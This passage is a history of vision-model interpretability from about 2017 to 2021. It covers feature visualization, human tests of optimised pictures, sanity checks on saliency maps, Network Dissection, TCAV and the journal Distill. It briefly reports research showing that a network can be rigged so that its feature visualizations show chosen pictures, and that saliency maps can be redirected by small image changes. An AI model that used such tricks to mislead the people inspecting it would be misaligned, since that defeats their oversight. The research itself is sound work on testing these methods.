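A single optimised picture can mislead even when it is free of noise. The picture for one channel in the middle of InceptionV1 showed eyes and downward curves, so the channel looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. To find out what else excited a channel, the team optimised several pictures together, with a reward for differences between them.

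The measure of difference came from artistic style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of a given painting. For each picture, the method fills in a table G whose entry for channels i and j is

G(i, j) = the sum, over all positions, of (activation of i) × (activation of j)

The table records which channels are active together and ignores where in the picture this happens. The method then maximises the channel's activation in every picture while penalising similarity between the pictures' tables, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. With this diversity term, some of the pictures for the supposed dog's-head channel had no eyes and others had upward curves. Fur texture described all of them better than a dog's head did. Real photographs were broadly consistent with this, although one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The diversity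 term could also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, to make the pictures differ.

Some channels had no common theme. Visualizations of channel 55 in mixed4e, a later layer, showed cats, foxes and car bodies. The article concludes that "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". Researchers later called such neurons polysemantic and developed theories of why they occur.

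The team also tried combinations of neurons as an alternative to single ones. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. But random combinations looked meaningful less often than single neurons did, and the team admitted that it had "almost no clue" how to choose good ones. This problem arose from applying a vision method to a vision model, and it later became a focus of much of mechanistic interpretability.

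### Testing the pictures on people

The photographs that most excite a channel can leave unclear what it is responding to, as with the bird on the branch. *Feature Visualization* argues for generating a picture because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

A group at the University of Tübingen tested the pictures. One of its members, Matthias Bethge, had helped to invent the style transfer technique behind the diversity term. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that did the opposite. The images were either optimised pictures or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel more. They would be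 right half the time by guessing.

People were right 82% of the time (±4 points) with optimised pictures, so the pictures did carry information. They were right 92% of the time (±2 points) with photographs, and answered almost four seconds faster. The group had included photographs only as a baseline and was surprised by the result. This experiment had just ten participants, but a second with 23 found a wider gap, with 91% for photographs and 72% for optimised pictures. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels hand-picked for their clarity gave much the same result as random ones.

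The comparison may favour photographs, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That reply is fair for most uses, but the comparison still doesn't test the claim about causes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. The patch reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knew that a channel responded to eyes, for example, should choose the copy with the eyes showing.

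The experiment drew on 323 online workers, each of whom saw one kind of help:

| Help given | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | about 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimised pictures gave no detectable advantage over photographs. Even always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, which requires no knowledge of the channel, was right about 63% of the time. The patches had a fixed size and shape and may have covered the important region poorly, so the test could have missed a small advantage. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that optimised pictures isolate causes much better than photographs do.

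Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network the method's designers had tuned it for. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, with 767 channels or other units and more than 130,000 answers. Photographs helped people more than optimised pictures did wherever they compared the two. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, including one trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. People also did much worse on slightly harder questions. When the two test photographs came from near the extremes of a unit's range instead of the very ends, accuracy with optimised pictures fell almost to chance.

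The Tübingen group's earlier papers list ordinary German science funding. The 2023 paper also acknowledges support for one author, Wieland Brendel, from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic AI risk. By then, some safety funding supported criticism of the method as well as its use.

The test itself had a flaw, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which should have given people almost no useful information. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they used the weakly exciting images to rule out an answer. Measured against these baselines, the two networks swap places in the 2023 ranking. The finding that photographs help people more than optimised pictures seems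 more reliable, because Borowski's group had also run a version without weakly exciting images, and people did better with photographs there too.

### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes an optimised picture the same way as a photograph. They first showed that someone with access to a network can rig it so that optimisation produces almost any picture they like, while the network classifies photographs as before. Few people would do this in practice, so their experiment on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more important.

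They compared the activations that a picture optimised for a class caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of that class. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those for photographs of two different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

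The paper also contains a mathematical argument. An optimised picture shows where a function reaches its maximum, and a maximum says little about the rest of the function. Consider an image with only two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two possible neurons:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so their optimised pictures are identical. But on the image (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. Someone who has only the pictures can do no better than guess 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the highest and lowest points can guarantee a better prediction than the value halfway between the maximum and minimum.

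This result concerns guarantees, so it is weaker than it may sound. It shows that any reader of the pictures will fail on some network, but it doesn't show that readers usually fail on ordinary trained networks. Borowski's participants were right far more often than chance. The result also depends on the pictures being true extremes. With Simonyan's penalty on ‖x‖², the pictures for f and g would be different, each proportional to the neuron's own weights. This way around the result works neatly for weighted sums but not for deep networks, because their slopes change from one image to the next.

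The paper recommends using optimised pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs. The 2017 team would probably not have objected, since its article had warned that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and the team had repeatedly checked pictures against photographs. Olah answered questions for Borowski's group and discussed the later paper with Geirhos's group.

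### Attempts at better pictures

Other vision researchers responded by improving the method. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reported that on a newer network the 2017 recipe put far more energy into fine waves than photographs contain. Slowing the growth of those waves during optimisation was no longer enough. The paper's method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average across real photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phase, which determines where the crests of each wave fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser can still draw a shark. In the paper's experiments, MACO needed only two kinds of random alteration, cropping and added noise, while the older method was run with ten.

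Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people, using a version of the covered-patch task and three networks. People who saw MACO pictures did significantly better than those who saw pictures from the 2017 method, who did not differ significantly from people who saw no pictures. But no group saw photographs, so the study doesn't address Borowski's main finding. Fel and colleagues also concede that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something that photographs rarely contain, a method that makes images look natural may hide it.

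In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that both the 2017 method and MACO filled pictures made from newer networks with repeated patterns, since each extra copy of a dog's eye, for example, can raise the activation further. Instead of maximising activations, VITAL records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to a set of reference photographs, then adjusts the new picture until its activations have a similar spread of high and low values. A picture with twenty eyes would have too many high values to match. For neurons in the middle of a network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so that a picture for a bird's-beak detector doesn't fill up with the grass that birds stand on.

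Görgün and colleagues report that people found these pictures easier to understand. However, VITAL depends on photographs from the start. On the 2017 article's scale of constraints, it lies close to the end where the researcher looks through the dataset, and it relies heavily on the relevance weights to separate causes from correlates.

In 2026, Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, using sparse autoencoders to find features instead of taking single neurons. Participants saw a MACO picture of a feature, along with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature appeared in them, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the score was 86 for a network trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. The researchers also asked participants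 to describe features in words, and participants felt most confident about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

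## Saliency maps fail tests and neurons are measured, 2017 to 2020

In the late 2010s, interpreting an image classifier usually meant making a saliency map. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes such maps and similar importance scores as the most popular form of interpretation. Saliency maps were quick to compute and could be made for any trained network without altering it. They were also easy to show to people outside the field, such as a doctor who wanted to know which part of a scan had led to a diagnosis.

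The plain gradient map was noisy, and it had a blind spot known as saturation. Suppose a class score rises with a pixel's value until that value reaches 1, and then stays flat at 1. If the pixel's value is 2, the slope is zero, so the map marks the pixel as irrelevant even though the whole score came from it. By 2017 researchers had proposed many alternatives:

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value.
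- Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the photograph. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for half the journey and 0 for the rest, so the pixel gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full rise in the score.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph.
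- Guided backpropagation combines the gradient's rule with the deconvnet's. A value passes back through a neuron only if the neuron was on and the returning value is positive.
- GradCAM weights each channel in the last convolutional layer by its average effect on the class score and adds the channels up into a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

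Researchers had no way to check which saliency map was correct, because they would already have to know how the network reached its decision, which is what the map was supposed to reveal. So they often chose among maps by how sensible they looked.

### Same prediction, different map

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues compared saliency maps from two networks that make identical predictions. Five of the eight researchers worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and the other three at the Technical University of Berlin. One of the five was Dumitru Erhan, whose 2009 report had introduced optimised images.

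Their first network read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and the team changed the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. Take a neuron with weights (2, −1) and an image with pixels (1, 0), which becomes (0, −1) after the shift:

first network: 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 + 0 = 2
second network: 2 × 0 − 1 × (−1) + 1 = 2

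The slopes are (2, −1) in both networks, so the gradient maps are identical. Gradient times input gives (2, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. It assigns all the credit to a different pixel in each network, although the neuron does the same thing in both.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this test. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest value in the data, but failed with an image of zeros. When the team shifted the digits by a checkerboard pattern instead, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard showed up in the maps.

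Integrated gradients gives matching maps for the original and shifted data if the user shifts the baseline too. A defender of the method could argue that the user should do this, because the baseline is meant to represent an empty image. But the user then has to know what counts as empty, and Kindermans and colleagues also showed that different reasonable baselines can give very different maps of the same photograph. They considered saliency maps valuable and wanted to find out where the maps failed, since a misleading map could cause harm in medicine.

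In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou at Stanford kept the network fixed and altered the photograph. Their method resembles the one for making images that fool classifiers. It changes the pixels, within a tight limit, in whatever direction most alters the saliency map, and accepts the result only if the network still gives the same label. In one case the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the salient region moved to a cloud above it. Across 512 photographs, even random changes too small to notice left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after.

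The earlier three-pixel example, with the score max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 3x₃ − 1), shows how this can happen. Raising the third pixel of the image (1, 0, 0.33) to 0.34 switches on the second neuron. The score rises only from 2 to 2.02, but the third pixel's slope jumps from 0 to 3.

Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that a saliency map measures sensitivity at one exact image, and that it did so correctly both before and after the change. They thought the network was fragile, not that the method was broken. That distinction matters less to a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, which was one of their concerns. They also feared that an attacker could redirect a user's attention without changing the label.

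### Scrambling what the network has learned

The best-known tests also came from Google Brain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map.

In one test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. After each stage, they made a new saliency map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the work on small networks that classified digits or clothes.

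In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its saliency maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | What happened to the map as the weights became random | Overall verdict |
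|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It changed | Pass |
| GradCAM | It changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | It stayed the same | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | It stayed the same | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | It looked similar, but positive and negative values were scrambled | Mixed |

The label test gave similar results. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

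Integrated gradients and GradCAM gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies by the input, and random numbers multiplied by a photograph of a bird give a noisy photograph of a bird. Once the team took the signs of the values into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. GradCAM is listed as passing in the table, but on Inception v3 its maps scored close to those of the two methods that failed, by one of the team's measures of visual similarity.

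Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network and no training. Some of the pictures were strikingly similar. They worked out why for a very simple network with a single filter. In that network, a pixel's slope depends only on which of the nearby filter positions are switched on. This pattern is the same across a patch of clear sky, so the slopes there are equal. The pattern changes at the edge of a bird, so the outline appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. A viewer who sees the bird outlined may conclude that the network recognised it by its shape.

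### What the defenders replied

An earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random networks produced maps much like those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who also worked at Google, had already replied to that version in *A Note about* (2018). They traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. One was ignoring the signs of the pixel scores. The other concerned black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, these pixels always score exactly zero, so any two networks agree on them. Even two lists of random numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their places.

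When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels with ink on them, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the image by two different sets of random numbers and comparing the results. When they restored the signs of the maps' values, it fell to zero. They said this did not show that such maps were trustworthy, only that the experiment had not shown them to be untrustworthy. Adebayo's team accepted the point about signs, and the final paper reports the comparison both with and without them. But people look at the maps instead of computing correlations, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the pictures needed more work.

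A later objection was that most ImageNet photographs contain one large object near the centre, and even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object. Correct maps of trained and untrained networks would then look much alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

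This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the network at least some of the time. But for an ordinary photograph, the map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a map independent of the network is useless for debugging, but objected that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The test is still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

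The tests mainly undermined the habit of trusting a saliency map because it looked right. They did not show that all saliency maps are worthless, since the plain gradient from 2013 passed both Kindermans's test and Adebayo's. Guided backpropagation made more attractive pictures but passed only Kindermans's.

### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Meanwhile, other vision researchers were studying the units inside networks. At MIT, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of channels that Zhou's team had paid people to do in 2014. They combined several collections of images in which people had marked what was where, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested every channel against 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes:

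1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level that the channel exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it exceeds that level.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people labelled with each concept, over the whole collection.

The score is

overlap = (pixels in both regions) ÷ (pixels in either region)

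If a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150 and the two share 50, the overlap is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. The team counted a channel as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since a channel that marks 100 pixels and shares only 11 of them with 160 pixels of lamp would qualify, with a score of 11 ÷ 249 ≈ 0.044. The researchers found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. For the last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, where the available colours and textures often didn't fit, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

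With this measure the team could test the claim by Szegedy's group that random mixtures of neurons are just as meaningful as single ones. Imagine a layer with one channel for lamps and one for dogs. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two new channels:

new channel 1 = (lamp + dog) ÷ √2
new channel 2 = (lamp − dog) ÷ √2

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and the network will produce the same outputs. But neither new channel cleanly detects anything.

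Bau's team applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the count should have stayed about the same, so this is good evidence that individual channels are special in such networks. It is weaker evidence about carefully chosen mixtures of channels, since a few mixtures could be useful even if nearly all random directions are meaningless. The count also misses channels that detect concepts outside the labelled list.

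Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether networks separate the factors in a problem without being told to, and what kinds of training encourage this. They found that batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales activations during training, slightly improved accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Their funding came from the National Science Foundation, a fellowship paid for by the Office of Naval Research, and companies including Toyota, Google and Amazon. According to the biographies in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), Bau had worked on ranking for Google Image Search, and Aude Oliva's research covered neuroscience and cognitive science as well as vision.

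### Concepts as directions

Been Kim of Google Brain co-wrote both Kindermans's paper and Adebayo's. She also led work on an alternative to saliency maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose a concept and then measured how much the network's answer depended on it. Their method, TCAV, works as follows for stripes and zebras:

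1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, run both sets through the network, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction that points from "random" towards "striped" is the concept vector, v.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, multiplied by v.
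4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the result is positive.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the gradient for one photograph is (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, which is positive, so shifting the activations towards stripes raises the network's "zebra" output for this photograph. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, will produce a vector, so the team repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

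On InceptionV1, the method found that stripes were relevant to the class "zebra" and red to "fire engine". It also found that arms were more relevant to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, which quantified what the DeepDream team had guessed from its pictures. Other results suggested bias, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron".

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers overlaid with captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on the pictures. TCAV scores closely matched this reliance. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, when guessing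 would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because its users had already specified pictures and captions as the concepts to measure, and nobody tested how well people read TCAV scores.

Kim's team wanted a tool that people with little knowledge of machine learning could use. When they tried it on a network that grades eye disease, a doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give less weight to one type of lesion. They also wrote that interpretability helps to ensure that models "reflect our values", though their examples concern gender, race and medicine rather than AI alignment. They made pictures of their concept vectors with DeepDream code, for which they thanked Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert.

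### Removing the neurons that seem to matter

A neuron can respond to cats without the network relying on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, tested how much networks rely on individual neurons by removing them. They wanted to understand why some networks do well on new data while others only memorise their training examples. Removing neurons did much more damage to networks that had memorised random labels than to networks that had learned real patterns.

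They then considered neurons that respond mainly to one class. Borrowing from neuroscience, they defined

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The team set one neuron or channel at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became.

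Highly selective neurons were no more important than the rest. In a small digit classifier, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so selective channels tended to matter less. Removing selective channels from an ImageNet network did no more harm than removing other channels.

The experiment measured only selectivity for classes, so it does not show that easily understood neurons are unimportant, as people sometimes conclude. A curve detector is easy to understand but would have a low selectivity score because it responds to many classes. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita of one such feature, the angle of an edge, which found that removing the most angle-selective neurons hurt accuracy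 more than removing less selective ones.

Removing neurons one at a time can also make useful neurons look dispensable. If three channels detect cats, the network may manage without any one of them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which researchers removed many units together and found signs that class selectivity is mildly helpful. It also describes later experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity during training to test whether networks need to develop it. The less selective networks coped better with corrupted images.

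### A word for sceptics

The circuits work at OpenAI began when many researchers distrusted saliency maps and had reasons to doubt single neurons too. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote two of Chris Olah's 2024 recollections of why he chose the word "mechanistic" to set circuits apart from saliency maps. He recalled that many of his colleagues at Google Brain had been deeply sceptical of the maps. He also recalled a walk shortly before he left, when a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like that to see that he was doing something quite different and to give it a second look.

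The colleague is unnamed and nobody else has described the conversation, but the papers by Kindermans and Adebayo show that saliency maps faced serious criticism inside Google Brain at the time. They also show that the sweeping version of that criticism went too far. The critics thought some methods had passed their tests, and Kim was building a new method.

The published record of the term "mechanistic interpretability" begins later than the events Olah recalled. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first public use to the Circuits articles in the online journal *Distill*, and their slides date it to March 2020, when *Zoom In* appeared. The passage they quote from that essay describes a wish to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". It uses "mechanistic" as an adjective and does not name a field. They credit the first explicit definition of "mechanistic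 interpretability" to a 2021 paper by Olah's group at Anthropic. The emphasis on weights fits Olah's later explanation. Saliency maps, Network Dissection and TCAV all describe how a network responds to images, and none of them derives an algorithm from the connections between neurons.

Both recollections are about winning over sceptical machine learning researchers, who in 2020 mostly thought about images. Saphra found that, among papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest general meetings, more than three times as many cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any of the conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics. Researchers who studied language models were already using other methods, such as training small classifiers to find grammatical information in a network's activations, so a name that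 meant "not saliency maps" would have distinguished very little for them.

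## The journal Distill and its community, 2017 to 2021

*Distill*, where *Zoom In* appeared in 2020, was an online machine learning journal founded mainly to reward good explanation. Its articles, including *Feature Visualization*, were web pages with diagrams that readers could operate. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, colleagues at Google Brain, formally launched it on 20 March 2017 after running it informally for some months. In their announcement, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that no machine learning venue specialised in notations, visualisations and explanations, and that traditional publications could not display interactive figures. People who did this work therefore got little academic credit for it. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen was so keen on the interactive articles that he declared the word "readers" no longer sufficient in his own launch post (Nielsen, 2017).

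### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, set out the thinking behind the journal. Researchers rush out results without explaining them properly, and everyone who comes later has to do the work that the authors skipped. In a group of N people who all try to follow one another's research, each person writes one explanation and reads everyone else's, so the effort per person is roughly

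a + bN

where a is the effort of explaining and b is the effort of understanding one colleague. Suppose an explanation takes 10 hours to write and 4 hours to understand. With N = 50, each person spends 10 + 4 × 50 = 210 hours. If everyone spends 30 hours writing, and this halves the reading time, the total falls to 30 + 2 × 50 = 130. With N = 5, the same change raises the total from 30 hours to 40, so careful explanation pays off only once a field has grown. It also pays off mostly for other people. Olah and Carter thought that few good researchers were obscure on purpose. Explaining simply wasn't worth their while, and those who wanted to specialise in it had no career path.

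Olah probably had personal reasons for wanting a journal that would give unusual work legitimacy. His blog posts on deep learning had been read more than two million times, but in a farewell post (colah, 2017) he admitted feeling that his work was somehow illegitimate, because his main contribution was "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning". He also had no undergraduate degree. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults in his life became supportive only after he was given $100,000 to work on his own projects.

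Olah's farewell post gives three reasons for starting *Distill*: to support other explainers, to provide neutral ground for joint work, and to put some distance between his technical writing and himself. It doesn't list AI safety, and I doubt he left it out from caution, because the same post mentions his strong feelings about animal welfare and that he dropped out of university to support an accused terrorist. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, came a little closer to the subject. It called for transparency so that people could "understand and safely control" how machine learning works, though an engineer with no view about AI catastrophe could have written the same thing.

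### Who paid for the prize

The founders also set up an annual prize for clear explanation, with awards of about $10,000. Distill listed five sources for its $125,000 endowment: Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Olah gave $25,000. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk, gave the same amount, a fifth of the total.

Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains that a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems might make undesirable side effects less likely. The foundation also hoped to meet researchers who thought and wrote clearly and might be open to discussing AI risk. It expected clear explanation to make machine learning more interpretable over time, but this was "not a major consideration". DeepMind (2017)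 gave the value of good exposition as the reason for its own sponsorship.

Open Philanthropy had a safety motive for the grant, but the grant is weak evidence about who financed interpretability research. It is better evidence of early friendly contact between *Distill* and safety funders. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that it would have run equally well without the grant and only a 10% chance that it would not have gone ahead. By August 2018, the 2018 prize had drawn 59 submissions, but nobody had yet received it. The journal's editors were volunteers with other jobs, and the interpretability articles came largely from researchers employed by Google and later OpenAI.

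### How the journal reviewed its articles

Distill judged submissions on whether they advanced the research community's discussion, communicated outstandingly well and reported results honestly. It warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours. An editor first assessed the submission and then recruited outside reviewers, who raised their points on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Distill made the reviews of published articles public, and readers could continue to raise problems after publication.

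At first the editors also coached authors, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. An update from Distill (2018) reported that the journal had over a million readers with only 12 papers, but that its editors were exhausted and its reviews were slow and indecisive. The journal stopped promising this coaching. The community was so small that editors often knew a paper's authors or were among them, so the journal brought in temporary "acting editors" from outside.

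Distill's acting editors and reviewers came from mainstream research. Justin Gilmer, who co-wrote the sanity checks on saliency maps, was the acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018, and Qiqi Yan, who co-invented integrated gradients, was one of its reviewers. David Bau, who had led Network Dissection, reviewed the activation atlas article in 2019, and the vision researcher Phillip Isola was its acting editor.

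### Following a decision through named features

By 2018, researchers could make a picture of what a channel detected, but the picture did not show whether the channel mattered to a given decision. Saliency maps marked the important pixels but did not show what the network had detected there. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors combined the two methods to study InceptionV1.

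They began by pairing every channel with an optimised picture, and called the result a semantic dictionary. Researchers could then say "the floppy ear detector fired" instead of "neuron 538 fired a little bit". The team preferred pictures to verbal labels because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them.

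Next they estimated how much each activation contributed to a class score by multiplying it by the score's slope, the same approximation that the activation atlas work later used. The team could add up the contributions at each position, as in a saliency map, or for each channel. These invented contributions to the "Labrador retriever" score show what each sum hides:

| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Snout channel | Total for the position |
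|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tennis ball | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total for the channel | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The snout channel appears irrelevant in the bottom row, although it matters at both positions. The position totals don't show that two detectors contributed at the head.

The same calculation works between hidden layers. A user could start from "Labrador retriever", click on the floppy-ear channel that supported it, and see which channels in the earlier layer had most excited that channel. This came close to tracing an algorithm, but only for one photograph at a time. It also relied on gradients instead of reading the mechanism from the weights.

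A layer contains too many neurons for anyone to inspect this way, so the team also grouped them with non-negative matrix factorisation. The method lists a layer's activations in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it as a product:

activations ≈ (strength of each group at each position) × (share of each channel in each group)

No entry may be negative. For a layer with 784 positions and 256 channels, six groups need 784 × 6 + 6 × 256 = 6,240 numbers instead of 200,704. One group might cover an ear and the fur around it. Grouping always loses some information, so the user has to choose whether the groups should best reproduce the activations, to show what the network detected, or the contributions, to show what caused the decision. Each photograph also needs its own set of groups.

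"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" included a section on whether its displays could be trusted. It cited Kindermans's paper on unreliable saliency maps and discussed path dependence, in which the credit a feature receives depends on the order in which features change. Suppose two features, a and b, both rise from 0 to 1 and feed a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1). If a rises first, the output stays at 0 until b rises, so b gets all the credit, and the reverse happens if b rises first. The paper argued that this hardly matters between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. For layers further apart, it relied on the team's experience that attribution to high-level features was more consistent than attribution to pixels, which is weaker support than a measurement would have been. The team had also chosen InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful,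 so other networks might well have given less readable results.

Much of this was interface design. The authors wanted a grammar for combining displays, and they drew on data-visualisation research going back to the 1980s. According to their note on contributions, many of the ideas began with Alex Mordvintsev, who built demonstrations in 2015 that combined optimised pictures with activations. (The article also discusses people using such displays to give a network feedback on its reasoning, and ends by hoping for "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems".)

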